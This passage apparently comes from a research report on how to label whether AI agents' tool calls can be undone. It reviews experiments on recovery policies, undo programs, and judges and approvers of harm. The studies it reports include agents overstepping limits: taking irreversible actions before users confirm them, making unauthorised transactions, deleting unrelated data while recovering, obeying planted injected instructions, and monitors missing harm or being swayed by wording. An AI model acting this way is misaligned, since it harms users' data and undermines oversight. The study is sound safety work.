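In a sandbox, the recovery usually runs seconds after the call. In deployment, hours or days may pass before anyone notices a mistake, and returning to the starting state can then destroy work that other people have done in the meantime.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with edits to text files. They used four files, with either plain English characters or a wider set, and with either of the two common ways of marking the end of a line. In each file, an agent made an edit, and in some scenarios another writer then made a later one. They compared three recovery policies:

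- **Whole snapshot:** put back the saved file, whatever has happened since.
- **Unchanged-only guard:** put back the saved file only if nobody has edited it since the agent did.
- **Three-way merge:** use the saved version, the agent's version and the current version to remove the agent's edit and keep any later ones.

The test combined four files, four scenarios and three policies, for 48 observations. In 12 of them, no saved copy was available and the system withheld the edit, leaving 36 with something to recover. With no later edit, all three policies restored the original bytes in all four files. When another writer had later edited a separate paragraph, restoring the whole snapshot erased that later edit every time, the guard left the file unchanged, and the merge removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, restoring the snapshot again erased the later one,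 and the other two policies left the file unchanged.

Declining to undo the edit protects the later work but leaves the mistake in place. Someone then has to sort out the two edits by hand, which suggests labelling the edit R3 in that situation, even though it would have been R1 an hour earlier.

The Git and SQLite tests included later changes too. In a Git test, a contributor committed work after the agent did. The usual instruction to go back one commit then removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on disk. In a SQLite test, someone added a row to a table the agent had created, and dropping the table erased the row.

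The tool for changing data, `write_query`, gave a better result. Its changes were already permanent by the time it returned, so the standard cancel command, ROLLBACK, had nothing to cancel. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old values beforehand and wrote a reverse update that applied only if the agent's value was still there. For an invoice that an agent had marked as paid, such an update would look like this:

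`UPDATE invoices SET status = 'pending' WHERE id = 4711 AND status = 'paid'`

If somebody had since changed the status to "disputed", the condition would match no rows and the update would do nothing. Changes to other invoices would be unaffected.

| Agent's call | Later change by someone else | Recovery | Did the starting state return? | Did the later work survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Another commit | Go back one commit | No | No |
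| Create a table | New row in that table | Drop the table | Yes | No |
| Update a row | Change to another row | Conditional reverse update | No | Yes |
| Update a row | Change to the same row | Conditional reverse update, which matches nothing | No | Yes |

When others have also made changes, checking only whether the starting state has returned is the wrong test. It would pass the second recovery, which destroyed someone's data, and fail the third, which removed only the agent's change.

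*Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, gives a better standard for recovery, called selective undo. The result should be what would have happened if the undone operation had never occurred but all the later ones had. A sandbox makes this easy to compute. Starting from the snapshot *s*, the tester runs only the later change, *m*₂, and saves the result, *m*₂(*s*). The tester then resets the sandbox to *s*, runs the agent's call followed by *m*₂, applies the recovery procedure, and compares the outcome with *m*₂(*s*) instead of *s*.

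This fails when the later change depends on the earlier one. Nobody can add a row to a table that was never created, so the second row of the table above has no *m*₂(*s*) to compare with. Any recovery must either keep the agent's table or lose the row later added to it. Waghmare and Sufi's guarded version did not drop the table, which again leaves the decision to a person.

Sah and colleagues ran a larger test of selective undo on 300 tasks in EvoUndo. A first change altered the agent's own setup, a second legitimate change followed, and the recovery had to remove the first and keep the second. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times because it also erased the second change. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched worked in all 300 tasks when the second change was somewhere else, but in only 159 when it was in the same structure, such as another item in the same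 ordered list. Undo programs written by a language model did worse, succeeding in 243 and 131 tasks respectively. A labeller who tests a recovery procedure only against unrelated later changes would therefore overestimate how well it works.

In all of these tests, the later edits finished before the recovery began. In a real system, a guard could confirm that a file was unchanged, a colleague could save a new version a fraction of a second later, and the restore could then overwrite it. Waghmare and Sufi did not test such races, nor did they test crashes, expired backups or changed permissions. Where several people share a file or table, a label based on a one-at-a-time test should include a note that simultaneous edits were not tested.

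### Attaching conditions to the label

A tool's name reveals little about whether its effects can be undone, as closing a browser tab shows. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into five web editors, closed the tab, and tried to get the text back. Two of the editors, a plain text box and a rich text editor, saved nothing. Another saved to session storage, which the browser keeps for a single tab. The other two were one that saved every change to local storage, which outlasts the tab, and one that saved only the first edit. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeating every case gave the same results.

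| Editor | Open the address again (all three browsers) | Reopen the closed tab (Chromium, Firefox) | Reopen the closed tab (Safari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Saves to session storage | Nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Saves every change locally | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Saves only the first edit | First edit | Full draft | First edit |
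| Rich text editor, no saving | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile restored less text than reopening the tab. Of the four text boxes, only the one that saved every change locally recovered its full draft. With a separate profile, none of the text came back.

Waghmare and Sufi counted a recovery as exact only if the final visible text returned. A tester who checked only that the box wasn't empty would have counted the return of the first edit as a success, even though the user had lost the rest.

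The browsers themselves may not explain all of the differences in results, because Chromium and Firefox ran under automation without a visible window, while Safari ran on an ordinary desktop. Chromium needed an extension to reopen the exact tab. An agent without one might have to ask the user to reopen it, which would make the recovery R3 for that agent even though the full draft returns. The tests didn't cover drafts saved on a website's server, which many real editors keep.

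Waghmare and Sufi's registry labels closing a tab R3 in every case. The experiment suggests that R3 is too cautious for the editor that saves every change locally and perhaps not cautious enough for the rich text editor, so no single label for the tool would be right. However, the rich text editor's empty box doesn't prove that the text is gone for good.

Besides the environment and the actor's permissions, the label's record therefore needs the conditions under which the recovery works. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that it also identify the affected state, the saved information and the recovery action. For an R1 label on `git_commit`, such a record might read:

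- **Affected state:** the branch position, staged changes, files and merge markers
- **Authority:** the agent can write to the local repository
- **Saved information:** the previous commit, in the local history
- **Recovery action:** a soft reset by one commit
- **Conditions:** no merge was in progress, the agent's commit is still the latest on the branch, and nobody outside has received it

The first two conditions come from the experiments, and the third from the definition of R1. If a merge was in progress, the tester would have to find a recovery procedure that also restores the markers, or give the call a higher class.

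## What a successful or failed restoration proves

A round-trip test gives stronger evidence when the recovery works than when it fails. Suppose a tester at the first company deletes customer 4812, restores the record from the recycle bin, and finds no difference between the database before and after. Unless the comparison missed something, the tester now knows a procedure that undoes the deletion from that starting state. If the restore command had failed, the tester would have learned only that this command doesn't work, because a backup or an export might still bring the record back.

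### The definition from planning research

Automated planning is the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal. Its researchers have studied reversible actions since at least 2008, because an agent that takes an irreversible one may never reach its goal. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, proposed a definition that covers the earlier ones. An action *a* is reversible over a set of states *S* if, for every state *s* in *S* where the agent can take the action, some sequence of further actions π leads back to *s*:

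π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*

If the same sequence works from every state in *S*, the action is uniformly reversible.

One sequence of steps that restores the original state is enough to prove that an action is reversible from that state, though not from others. A failed restoration shows only that the sequence tried didn't work. To prove that the action is irreversible from that state, a tester would have to rule out every possible sequence, including those nobody has thought of.

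*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) calls an action irreversible over a set of states *S* only if there is no way back from any of them. Many tool calls would be neither reversible nor irreversible by the paper's definitions, such as deleting a file when some folders have version history and others don't.

Morak and colleagues showed that, even with a complete description of the environment, deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, July 2026) extends the definition of reversibility from single actions to templates, such as "load a package onto a truck" for any package and any truck. A template is roughly like a tool, and an action is like a single call to that tool. If the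 condition on the starting states can be any formula of first-order logic, no program can correctly decide for every template whether all its actions are reversible. If the list of objects is fixed, a program can decide this, but the memory it needs may grow exponentially.

A labeller doesn't even have a complete description of the software, so trying a limited number of procedures is usually the only practical option.

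### When a failure is conclusive

A tester can sometimes prove that no undo procedure would work, without trying them all. Suppose the tester sets up two copies of the third company's system that differ only in customer 4812's phone number, and deletes the customer in both. If the two copies are now identical, including their logs and backups, any undo program would receive the same input from each and produce the same output, which could restore the correct phone number in at most one of them.

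In the notation of the previous section, the tester looks for two different starting states *s*₁ and *s*₂ with *m*(*s*₁) = *m*(*s*₂) and *w*(*s*₁) = *w*(*s*₂). The 2026 planning paper uses the same argument to prove that a fixed undo sequence can work from every state only if the action's preconditions determine everything that the action and the undo touch. The timeout change fails this condition because the earlier value could have been anything.

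This proof covers every procedure that reads only what the tester compared. It doesn't cover deleted data that remains on the disk until something overwrites it, which an ordinary file comparison would miss but a specialist might recover. It also doesn't cover copies held elsewhere, such as a customer's phone number, which the customer presumably knows. Even with those limits, it supports an R4 label much better than a failed restore command does.

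### EvoUndo's definition

The planning definition requires the undo to work every time. In EvoUndo, Sah and colleagues allow for occasional failures and make the available undo operations part of the definition. A change *m* is recoverable if there is a pair (*w*, *u*) in *L* such that, for starting states *s* drawn from *Q*,

Pr[ *u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*), *r*) ≃ *s* and *E* ⊆ *C* ] ≥ *τ*

Here *w* and *u* are the capture and undo programs from the previous section, and *r* is the receipt that *u* also gets. The other symbols mean:

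- *L* is the set of capture and undo programs that the tester allows.
- *Q* is a distribution of starting states, which determines how often each kind of state comes up.
- ≃ means "equivalent under the chosen comparison rules".
- *E* ⊆ *C* means that every observed effect of the change is on a declared list, *C*, which the undo must cover.
- *τ* is the required probability of success, which Sah and colleagues set at 0.85.

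A change is recoverable if some allowed pair of capture and undo programs restores an equivalent state often enough across the starting states that matter. Recoverability therefore depends on *L*, *Q*, *C* and *τ* as well as on the change itself, so a label that omits them is incomplete.

### The same change with different undo tools

Sah and colleagues gave a language model one attempt at each of 600 tasks that required changes to an agent's own setup. The change didn't work in 122 cases. It worked and passed the recovery test in 281, and worked but failed the recovery test in the other 197.

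They then tried to undo those 197 changes with a reference solver, a fixed program that uses no language model. Before each step of a change, the solver saves whatever the step will alter. It then undoes the steps in reverse order. It makes one attempt and doesn't search for alternatives.

The solver had two sets of operations. With the basic set, it could save and restore settings, prompts, registered tools and request-routing rules. With the larger set, it could also handle files, network connections, event listeners (code that runs when something happens) and the ordered filters that process each request, and it could combine these operations in a chosen order.

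| Kind of change | Worked but failed the recovery test | Solver succeeded with the basic set | Solver succeeded only with the larger set | Solver failed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools | 47 | 45 | 0 | 2 |
| Request filters | 75 | 0 | 72 | 3 |
| Event listeners | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Files and connections | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Several kinds at once | 31 | 3 | 27 | 1 |
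| **Total** | **197** | **48** | **143** | **6** |

Given the same changes, the solver could undo 48 with the basic set and 191 with the larger set. A tester with the basic set would have found no way to undo any of the 75 changes to request filters, while a tester with the larger set would have undone 72 of them. Railway made a similar change outside the laboratory when it extended its 48-hour restore window to deletions made through its programming interface.

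The last six changes weren't irreversible either. In four, the solver got the position of a filter wrong, and in the other two it confused a tool's name in the registry with its identifier. Sah and colleagues attribute all six failures to the solver's rules and don't claim that the changes are impossible to undo.

If a labeller had treated the 197 initial failures as proof of irreversibility, at least 191 of the labels (97%) would have been wrong. This share is probably unusually high because EvoUndo works on a simulated setup that leaves out external services and lets a program save almost anything before a change. More of the failures in calls to real business software would presumably reflect a real loss of data.

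### How many successes are enough

An undo program that works from one starting state might fail from another, so EvoUndo tests each program from many. Ten practice states are visible during development, and the program must succeed from all of them. EvoUndo then tests it on two hidden sets of 20 states. One set varies the same things as the practice states, such as extreme values and whether a tool already existed. The other has structural differences, such as unfamiliar groups of settings, deeper folders and conflicting network connections.

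On each hidden set, Sah and colleagues take the observed success rate *p̂*, subtract a margin for chance, and require the result to be at least 0.85:

*p̂* − 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/20) ≥ 0.85

With 19 successes the result is 0.95 − 0.096 = 0.854, which passes. With 18 it is 0.90 − 0.131 = 0.769, which fails. The rule therefore requires at least 19 successes out of 20 on each set.

The formula understates the uncertainty when the success rate is near 100%. For 20 successes out of 20 it gives a margin of zero, although 20 runs can't prove that a procedure never fails. A more reliable calculation starts from the true failure rate *f*, the share of all starting states in *Q* from which the procedure fails. The chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *f*)²⁰, which is about 5% when *f* is 14%. By the usual one-sided 95% standard, a perfect score on 20 states therefore rules out only failure rates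 above about 14%. For 19 successes out of 20, the limit is about 22%.

Sah and colleagues also rescored their results by combining the two hidden sets and using a more cautious formula, and none of their decisions changed. This makes their counts of recovered changes more reliable than if they had used the rule alone, but the rule is still a weak basis for labelling an individual call.

The same calculation gives the number of consecutive successes needed for a stricter limit.

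| Successes with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One successful round trip is very weak evidence of how often the recovery would work elsewhere, but lowering the limit on the failure rate to 1% takes 299 tests per call. At Caper's speed of about 1.5 seconds per test, running that many for each of 100,000 calls, one after another, would take about 17 months, compared with 42 hours for one test each. A labeller with many calls will probably have to reserve the larger samples for calls where a wrong label would do the most damage.

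The calculation also assumes that each test starts from a state drawn independently from *Q*. Running a deterministic tool 20 times from one snapshot produces the same result 20 times, so the 20 runs test only one starting state.

### Choosing the starting states

The variety of tests can matter more than their number. Sah and colleagues took 300 new tasks and varied the practice states in which an undo program had to work. They then tested each passing program on 100 hidden states, this time allowing a few failures.

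| Practice states | Programs that passed | Of these, failed the hidden check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 varied | 179 | 30 (17%) |
| 5 varied | 168 | 17 (10%) |
| 10 varied | 134 | 8 (6%) |
| 20 varied | 105 | 0 |
| 10 from a narrow range | 173 | 20 (12%) |

Testing on ten states from a narrow range caught fewer bad programs than testing on five varied ones. Testing on twenty varied states caught them all, but with zero failures among 105 programs, the true failure rate could still be nearly 3%.

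The strictest test, which used 20 practice states, also rejected good programs. Of the 195 programs it rejected, 47 would have passed the hidden check. None of the 50 programs for event listeners passed the practice states, but 32 met the hidden standard. Some of these rejections are due to chance, since a procedure that works 96% of the time has a 56% chance of failing at least once in 20 tests. A labeller who accepts only procedures that never fail will put some calls in too high a class, and a model trained on those labels will interrupt users more than it needs to.

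Lowering the required success rate can hide a failure that the agent could have predicted, so it isn't always the right remedy. Suppose that one in 20 repositories in a test set is in the middle of a merge, and that Git's usual undo for a commit loses the merge markers in that case. The undo would succeed in the other 19 and pass EvoUndo's rule. But the agent can check for a merge before it commits, so a label that applies only when no merge is in progress is more useful than a success rate. The tester should look at what the failing states have in common before treating failures as a percentage.

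### Recoveries with uncertain outcomes

The same recovery can turn out differently even from the same state. Med, Chrpa and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reversibility for such cases in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*. An action is weakly reversible if, after each of its possible outcomes, the agent might get back to the starting state. It is strongly reversible if the agent has a plan that is certain to get it back eventually, assuming that any outcome that remains possible will eventually occur.

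Canonaco and colleagues also consider the cost of returning to an earlier state. In their example, a shopping agent orders an item that was in its cart. Returning a shipped item costs 10 units, and every other action costs 1. To get the item back in the cart, the agent has to cancel or return the order, search for the item again, and add it to the cart. This costs 3 units if the order hasn't shipped and 12 if it has. But if the item becomes unavailable just before the agent adds it, the agent has to search again. This could happen any number of times, so the cost has no upper limit.

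A sandbox test that cancels the order early and finds the item at once would record a successful recovery at a cost of 3. That would be evidence for weak reversibility, but an R2 label requires a limited cost that the agent can know beforehand. Initially adding the item to the cart is different because the agent can undo either outcome for 1 unit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent get human approval for actions whose recovery cost has no acceptable upper limit.

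The limit also depends on what counts as recovery. If the user only wants the order gone and doesn't care about the cart, the cost in this example is never more than 10. As with the equality test, the tester should decide this before running anything.

### When an agent does the undoing

A tester could ask an AI agent to undo each call instead of writing recovery procedures by hand. This would save a lot of work, but the label would then partly measure the agent's skill.

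EvoUndo shows how large this effect can be, because the reference solver had already established which changes were recoverable. For the 48 changes that the basic set could undo, the model gpt-oss-120b wrote no working undo programs when the feedback named only the affected part of the system and the general fault. It succeeded with 38 when the feedback also listed exactly what still differed from the original state. On 48 changes that needed the larger set, gpt-oss-120b undid 47 and Qwen3.8-27B undid 18. The two models ran under different settings, so the gap may not be entirely due to ability. Still, a labeller who relied on Qwen would have found no recovery for 30 changes that a simple program could undo.

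In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate Linux and Windows desktops with a mouse and keyboard. They stopped partway through tasks that an agent could complete, had the same model deliberately take a wrong step, and then measured whether the agent returned to the state before the mistake.

Agents rarely returned to the earlier state unprompted. When they had up to ten steps on Linux, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to it in 6.4% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 5.2%. With only two steps, the figures were 27% and 18%. Extra steps probably lowered the rate because the agents were still trying to finish the task, which took them further from the earlier state. Carrying on isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may be the best response to a wrong click. But because agents often carry on, a tester can't judge whether a call is reversible by whether an agent happens to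 reverse it.

Telling the agents to restore the earlier state raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. The gain varied a lot between models and did not depend only on general ability. EvoCUA-32B completed 55% of ordinary Linux tasks, compared with 17% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. But when asked to undo a single wrong step on Linux, EvoCUA succeeded at most 4.4% of the time in any of four settings, while UI-TARS succeeded at least 26.7% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because each model faced mistakes from its own runs. Bang and colleagues suggest that EvoCUA's extensive training on moving tasks forward may have weakened its ability to return to an earlier state.

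Bang and colleagues' test for a successful recovery could be useful to labellers. Two desktops can look identical while a hidden setting differs, so besides checking that the screen matches, they replay the rest of the original task from the restored state and check that it still succeeds. This catches hidden changes that affect the task but misses others. For example, the replay could still succeed if the agent deleted an unrelated file while trying to recover.

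### Repairs that people prefer

Other research evaluates how well an agent cleans up after harm, rather than whether the earlier state returned. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) introduces BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that begin after an agent has already caused harm. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public channel. The paper describes a recovery that deliberately ends in a different state from the original. The agent deletes the message, checks who still has access to the file, shares it in the correct channel and explains the error to the people concerned.

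BackBench has no exact target, so human raters compare two complete recoveries from the same harm and choose the better one. Li and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and with a second model, trained on people's preferences, that chose among ten recovery plans. Raters preferred the recoveries from the plans it chose about 67% of the time. The same agent, facing the same harms, produced better repairs with better planning.

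These comparisons can't support an R1 label, since the winning recovery may leave a lot unrestored. They are closer to R2, which requires a result that the responsible party accepts. But when two people in the study independently compared the same pair of written recovery plans, their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value, such as speed or being consulted. An R2 label based on one rater's approval might therefore not hold for the next user.

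### Recoveries that cause further harm

An agent's recovery attempt can also make things worse. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write blocks of code containing several calls. If a block fails halfway, the earlier calls have already taken effect. The agent gets an error message, rewrites the block and continues. Trofimov and Novikov call this a recovery, although the agent is trying to finish the task, not to undo anything.

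They sampled 200 such failures from recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and replayed them to compare the databases before and after. In 143 cases they could confirm that the failed block had changed something and could judge what happened next. In 30 of these, the agent went on to cause harm that remained at the end of the run. When the cases are weighted to represent all the recorded failures, the share is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

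Twenty of the 30 repeated a completed action, such as an order. Four removed data unrelated to the task, and six made other wrong changes. In three cases, gpt-oss-20b emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. A monitoring rule for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates in the wider sample, but only 41% of all the harm.

The estimate may not apply to current agents in other software. Nearly all of the confirmed cases involved one shopping app, and only nine of the 200 sampled failures came from models released in 2026. The rate was 29.5% for models from before 2025 and 14.6% for later models, but most of the later models' cases came from one small model.

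The study points to a gap in the labels. The five classes assume that a call succeeds, so a label doesn't show whether recovery is possible when a block of calls stops halfway. If agents will submit calls in blocks, the tester should also interrupt some of the blocks and test recovery from that point.

Agents can still help find recovery procedures. When an agent succeeds and the full comparison confirms it, the tester can save its steps as a script and run it from other starting states, so that later tests don't depend on the agent's skill. When an agent fails, the call should stay unresolved unless there is separate evidence that the information is gone. The record should include the model's name, its instructions, the feedback it received and its step limit, so that someone can repeat the attempt with a better agent.

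## How observed results compare with the judgement of people and models

Running a call and testing its recovery takes more work than asking a person or a model for a label. The extra work is worthwhile only if judged labels are often wrong in ways that a test would correct. Most of the evidence on this is about harm, meaning damage the user didn't ask for, which is separate from reversibility. But judging either requires working out what a call does, and the studies of harm show how well models do that from text.

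### Identical commands with different effects

To test Caper, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of cases like their `make clean` example, in which one command has different effects in two workspaces.

The comparison started with 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had written. In each, the user asks the agent to do an ordinary job, such as deploying a website or running tests, by running a tool that comes with the project. In the dangerous version, the tool also deletes a file that the request doesn't mention, or overwrites it with a stub such as `// removed`. In the harmless version, the tool only does the job. The request, the command and all the other files are the same in both versions.

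The damaging code came in up to four forms: a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a Makefile that reaches the code through two scripts, and a compiled program without its source code. This gave 102 dangerous tasks and 102 twins, where blocking the command was always a mistake. A program scored the dangerous tasks from the final files, so the scores didn't depend on a model's opinion.

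Wu and colleagues compared Caper with five approvers that read text. CARE mainly checks commands against fixed rules, Auto Mode is the approver built into Claude Code, and the other three are models that classify requests or actions as safe or unsafe.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks where it blocked the harmful command | Twins where it blocked the harmless command |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
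| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% |

None of the five text-based approvers blocked the dangerous commands more often than the harmless ones. Making the approvers stricter or more lenient would not help much, because the block rates for both kinds of command would rise or fall together.

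### Predicted effects and observed effects

Wu and colleagues also tested having a model read the code and predict what a call will do, which would let a labeller avoid running the call. They kept the same approving model, gpt-5.6-luna, and changed the evidence it received. The same model made the predictions by reading the command and the files the command referred to, following references up to three levels deep and reading at most 16 files. It couldn't read compiled programs.

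| Evidence the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | 17.6% | None |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented about as much harm as observation. Harm occurred in four of 102 tasks with predicted effects and in eight with observed effects, but with one run per task, this difference is too small to show that prediction is safer. The results differed much more for the harmless twins, where the approver blocked 63 commands with predicted effects and one with observed effects.

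Compiled programs, whose code the predictor couldn't read, account for only some of the refusals. The approver blocked all 24 of these twins, but it also blocked 39 of the other 78, whose code was available. Wu and colleagues argue that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. It is reasonable to refuse a script that might delete something, but that reason no longer applies once the approver has a report that nothing disappeared.

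When the approver saw only the command, its decisions depended on how the command looked. It blocked every harmless twin that the agent ran as `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but only 3 of the 52 harmless twins run as `make go`.

The mistakes came from missing information. As a check on the benchmark, Wu and colleagues gave two models the full code of each tool and a complete list of the file changes from a run. Both models classified all 204 tasks correctly in all three attempts.

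In a training set, a blocked twin corresponds to a harmless call labelled as one where the agent should stop and ask. On tasks like these, someone who labelled calls by prediction would catch nearly all the dangerous ones but would also put more than half of the harmless ones in too high a class.

The 61.8% figure comes from a benchmark in which damage is deliberately hidden in code, where running the code has the greatest advantage, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary commands. Wu and colleagues also used SABER, a benchmark of development tasks with a wider range of harms. Harm occurred in 6.7% of its tasks with Caper and 14.8% with Auto Mode, the best text-based approver. But Caper's advantage disappeared in the two categories closest to irreversible loss. For data destruction, the rates were 14.3% with Caper and 13.0% with Auto Mode, and for file-system destruction they were 10.6% with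 Caper and 8.5% with CARE. A possible reason is that text-based approvers can recognise this damage from commands such as `rm` and `DROP TABLE`, which name what they destroy.

The usefulness of observed effects also depends on the competence of whoever reads them. When Wu and colleagues substituted a weaker approving model, the effects report cut the share of twins the model blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. With the stronger model, removing the changed lines of text from the report raised harm in the overwriting tasks from 3 cases to 10, but hardly changed it in the deletion tasks. A round-trip test relies less on a competent reader, because a program can compare the restored files with the originals.

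The benchmark counts a destroyed file as harm even if version history could restore it, so it doesn't test reversibility directly. But the results for one of the comparison systems, Zhong and colleagues' file system YoloFS, suggest how much of the damage an agent could have undone. YoloFS lets each command run, shows the agent what changed, and offers commands to revert it. The agent reverted something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those 66 ended in harm. It reverted nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Most of this damage was therefore probably restorable with YoloFS installed, and a labeller who copied the benchmark's "harmful" verdicts into an R4 column would get many of them wrong.

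### What the final state and the transcript reveal

Caper's approver reads about one command at a time, but Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, studied where evidence of harm appears in whole tasks. They used two judges with the same model and definition of harm. The transcript judge read the agent's instructions, tool calls and final message. The state judge did not see the transcript but could inspect the environment with read-only tools after the agent finished.

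The two judges both gave a verdict on 127 real harms.

| Tasks | Both judges found the harm | Only the state judge | Only the transcript judge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| **Total** | **66** | **33** | **10** | **18** |

The state judge found 78% of the harms and the transcript judge 60%. Together they found 86%. The transcript judge did worst on browser tasks, where a click reveals much less about its effect than a shell command does. In one case the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy, which the transcript recorded as an ordinary write. The transcript judge found more harms than the state judge only on the desktop tasks, by 41 to 39. Human annotators had labelled those tasks from the transcripts, which probably favoured the transcript judge.

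Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge found were desktop tasks in which the agent obeyed a harmful instruction but left the computer's state unchanged. In three of the eight, the instruction came from text that someone had planted for the agent to read. Even a complete state diff would not reveal these harms, so finding them requires reading what the agent was asked to do and what it tried.

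Some of the state judge's other mistakes could be fixed simply by giving it a snapshot of the environment from before the task. Without one, it couldn't tell that some documents an agent deleted had ever existed. In another disputed case, the transcript judge apparently got credit for a harm that hadn't happened. The evidence was suspicious entries in a file of network addresses, but they seem to have been there before the agent started. Comparing the file with a snapshot would have settled this case too.

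A missing snapshot may also help explain why the state judge raised more false alarms than the transcript judge, 14 compared with 6 on 86 harmless desktop tasks. An unusual setting that the user chose long ago can look suspicious when the judge has no earlier snapshot to compare it with.

A snapshot doesn't help with delayed effects. In one task involving a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, the effect had not yet appeared when the state judge ran its check. A sandbox tester who compares states a few seconds after the call would miss it too.

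Setia and colleagues found that the state judge investigated less when it also had the transcript. On 150 desktop tasks, it made an average of 24.1 tool calls without the transcript and 12.6 with it. The judge with both kinds of evidence found 42 of the 61 desktop harms, while two judges with one kind each found 47 between them. In one browser task, the state judge found the harm without the transcript but reported none with it. A labeller who wants both an observed and a judged label should therefore probably collect them separately and compare them only afterwards.

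The wording of a transcript can also mislead a judge. Setia and colleagues had an agent run the same commands with the same results, changing only how the task described them. The transcript judge caught 1 of the 6 harms when a preamble stated that the action was authorised, and 4 of the 6 without it. The state judge caught all 6 both times. Six runs are too few to rule out chance, but the transcript judge's explanations also suggest that the wording mattered. In 27 of its 31 misses on the file and browser tasks, it described the action as authorised, instructed or routine.

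Authorisation can make an action acceptable, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can undo the action. A model that judges reversibility from a transcript might confuse the two and give a permanent deletion a lower class because the user had approved it. The study didn't test this.

### Judges that have the evidence and still miss the violation

The approvers in Caper's tests failed mostly because they couldn't see what the code did. Models also make mistakes when they can see the evidence. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday office work, with rules about what the agent must not do. In one task, the agent must review a list of scheduled jobs without deleting any. A program checks the agent's tool calls and the services' logs against the rules.

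The researchers then asked a model, Gemini 3 Flash, to find the same violations. Given the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the checking program, it missed 12 of 27 violations. When it also received the complete service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. The program's advantage therefore came from applying the rules mechanically rather than from having more evidence. In a larger test with runs from 14 agent models, Gemini working from the transcript missed 37 of 96 violations, or 38.5%.

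These percentages cover only violations that the program's rules can detect, and nobody knows how many others there were. The 12 missed cases appear to be real violations. Two reviewers, who didn't know which method had flagged each case, examined the full evidence, and the final decision supported the program every time. The missed cases included irreversible actions that the agent took before the user confirmed them, unauthorised transactions, and changes that corrupted data used later.

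For reversibility labels, this suggests using a program for any part of the decision that can be written as a check, such as whether two sets of files match, whether a backup exists, and whether the agent's account can restore it. A model given the definition of R1 and a long log might state the definition correctly and still fail to apply it to the log.

Models did much better on judgements with no fixed rule, such as the quality of a written answer. On a sample of 300 such items, the benchmark's model judges gave exactly the same score as human reviewers 95% of the time. This is encouraging for R2 labels, which partly depend on judging whether an imperfect repair is good enough, although the sampled items weren't about repairs.

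### Changes that only the request explains

Observation can't fully replace a judge of harm, because a state diff doesn't show the purpose of a change. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 21 ordinary business tools and unethical workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process. Another model judged whether each response carried out the request. The researchers then replayed the stored tool calls in a simulated company, starting from the same state each time, and recorded whether anything changed.

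| The judge's verdict | Responses replayed | Share that changed the simulated company |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carried out the harmful request | 14,499 | 74% |
| It objected in words but carried out the request anyway | 1,441 | 69% |
| Unclear | 197 | 45% |
| It used the tools defensively, for example to report the request | 685 | 98% |

The defensive responses changed the state most often, so a rule that treated every change as harmful would have marked down nearly all the agents that did the right thing. The simulation identified defensive changes by their destination, such as a message to a compliance office. But 570 of the 669 defensive responses that changed something included at least one change that this method couldn't distinguish from an ordinary business action.

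One task from Ye and colleagues shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The user asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a meeting, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. The agent commits a violation if it messages any of them without asking. If it does, the outbox contains one normal email, and only someone who has read the request and the contact list would know that the agent guessed.

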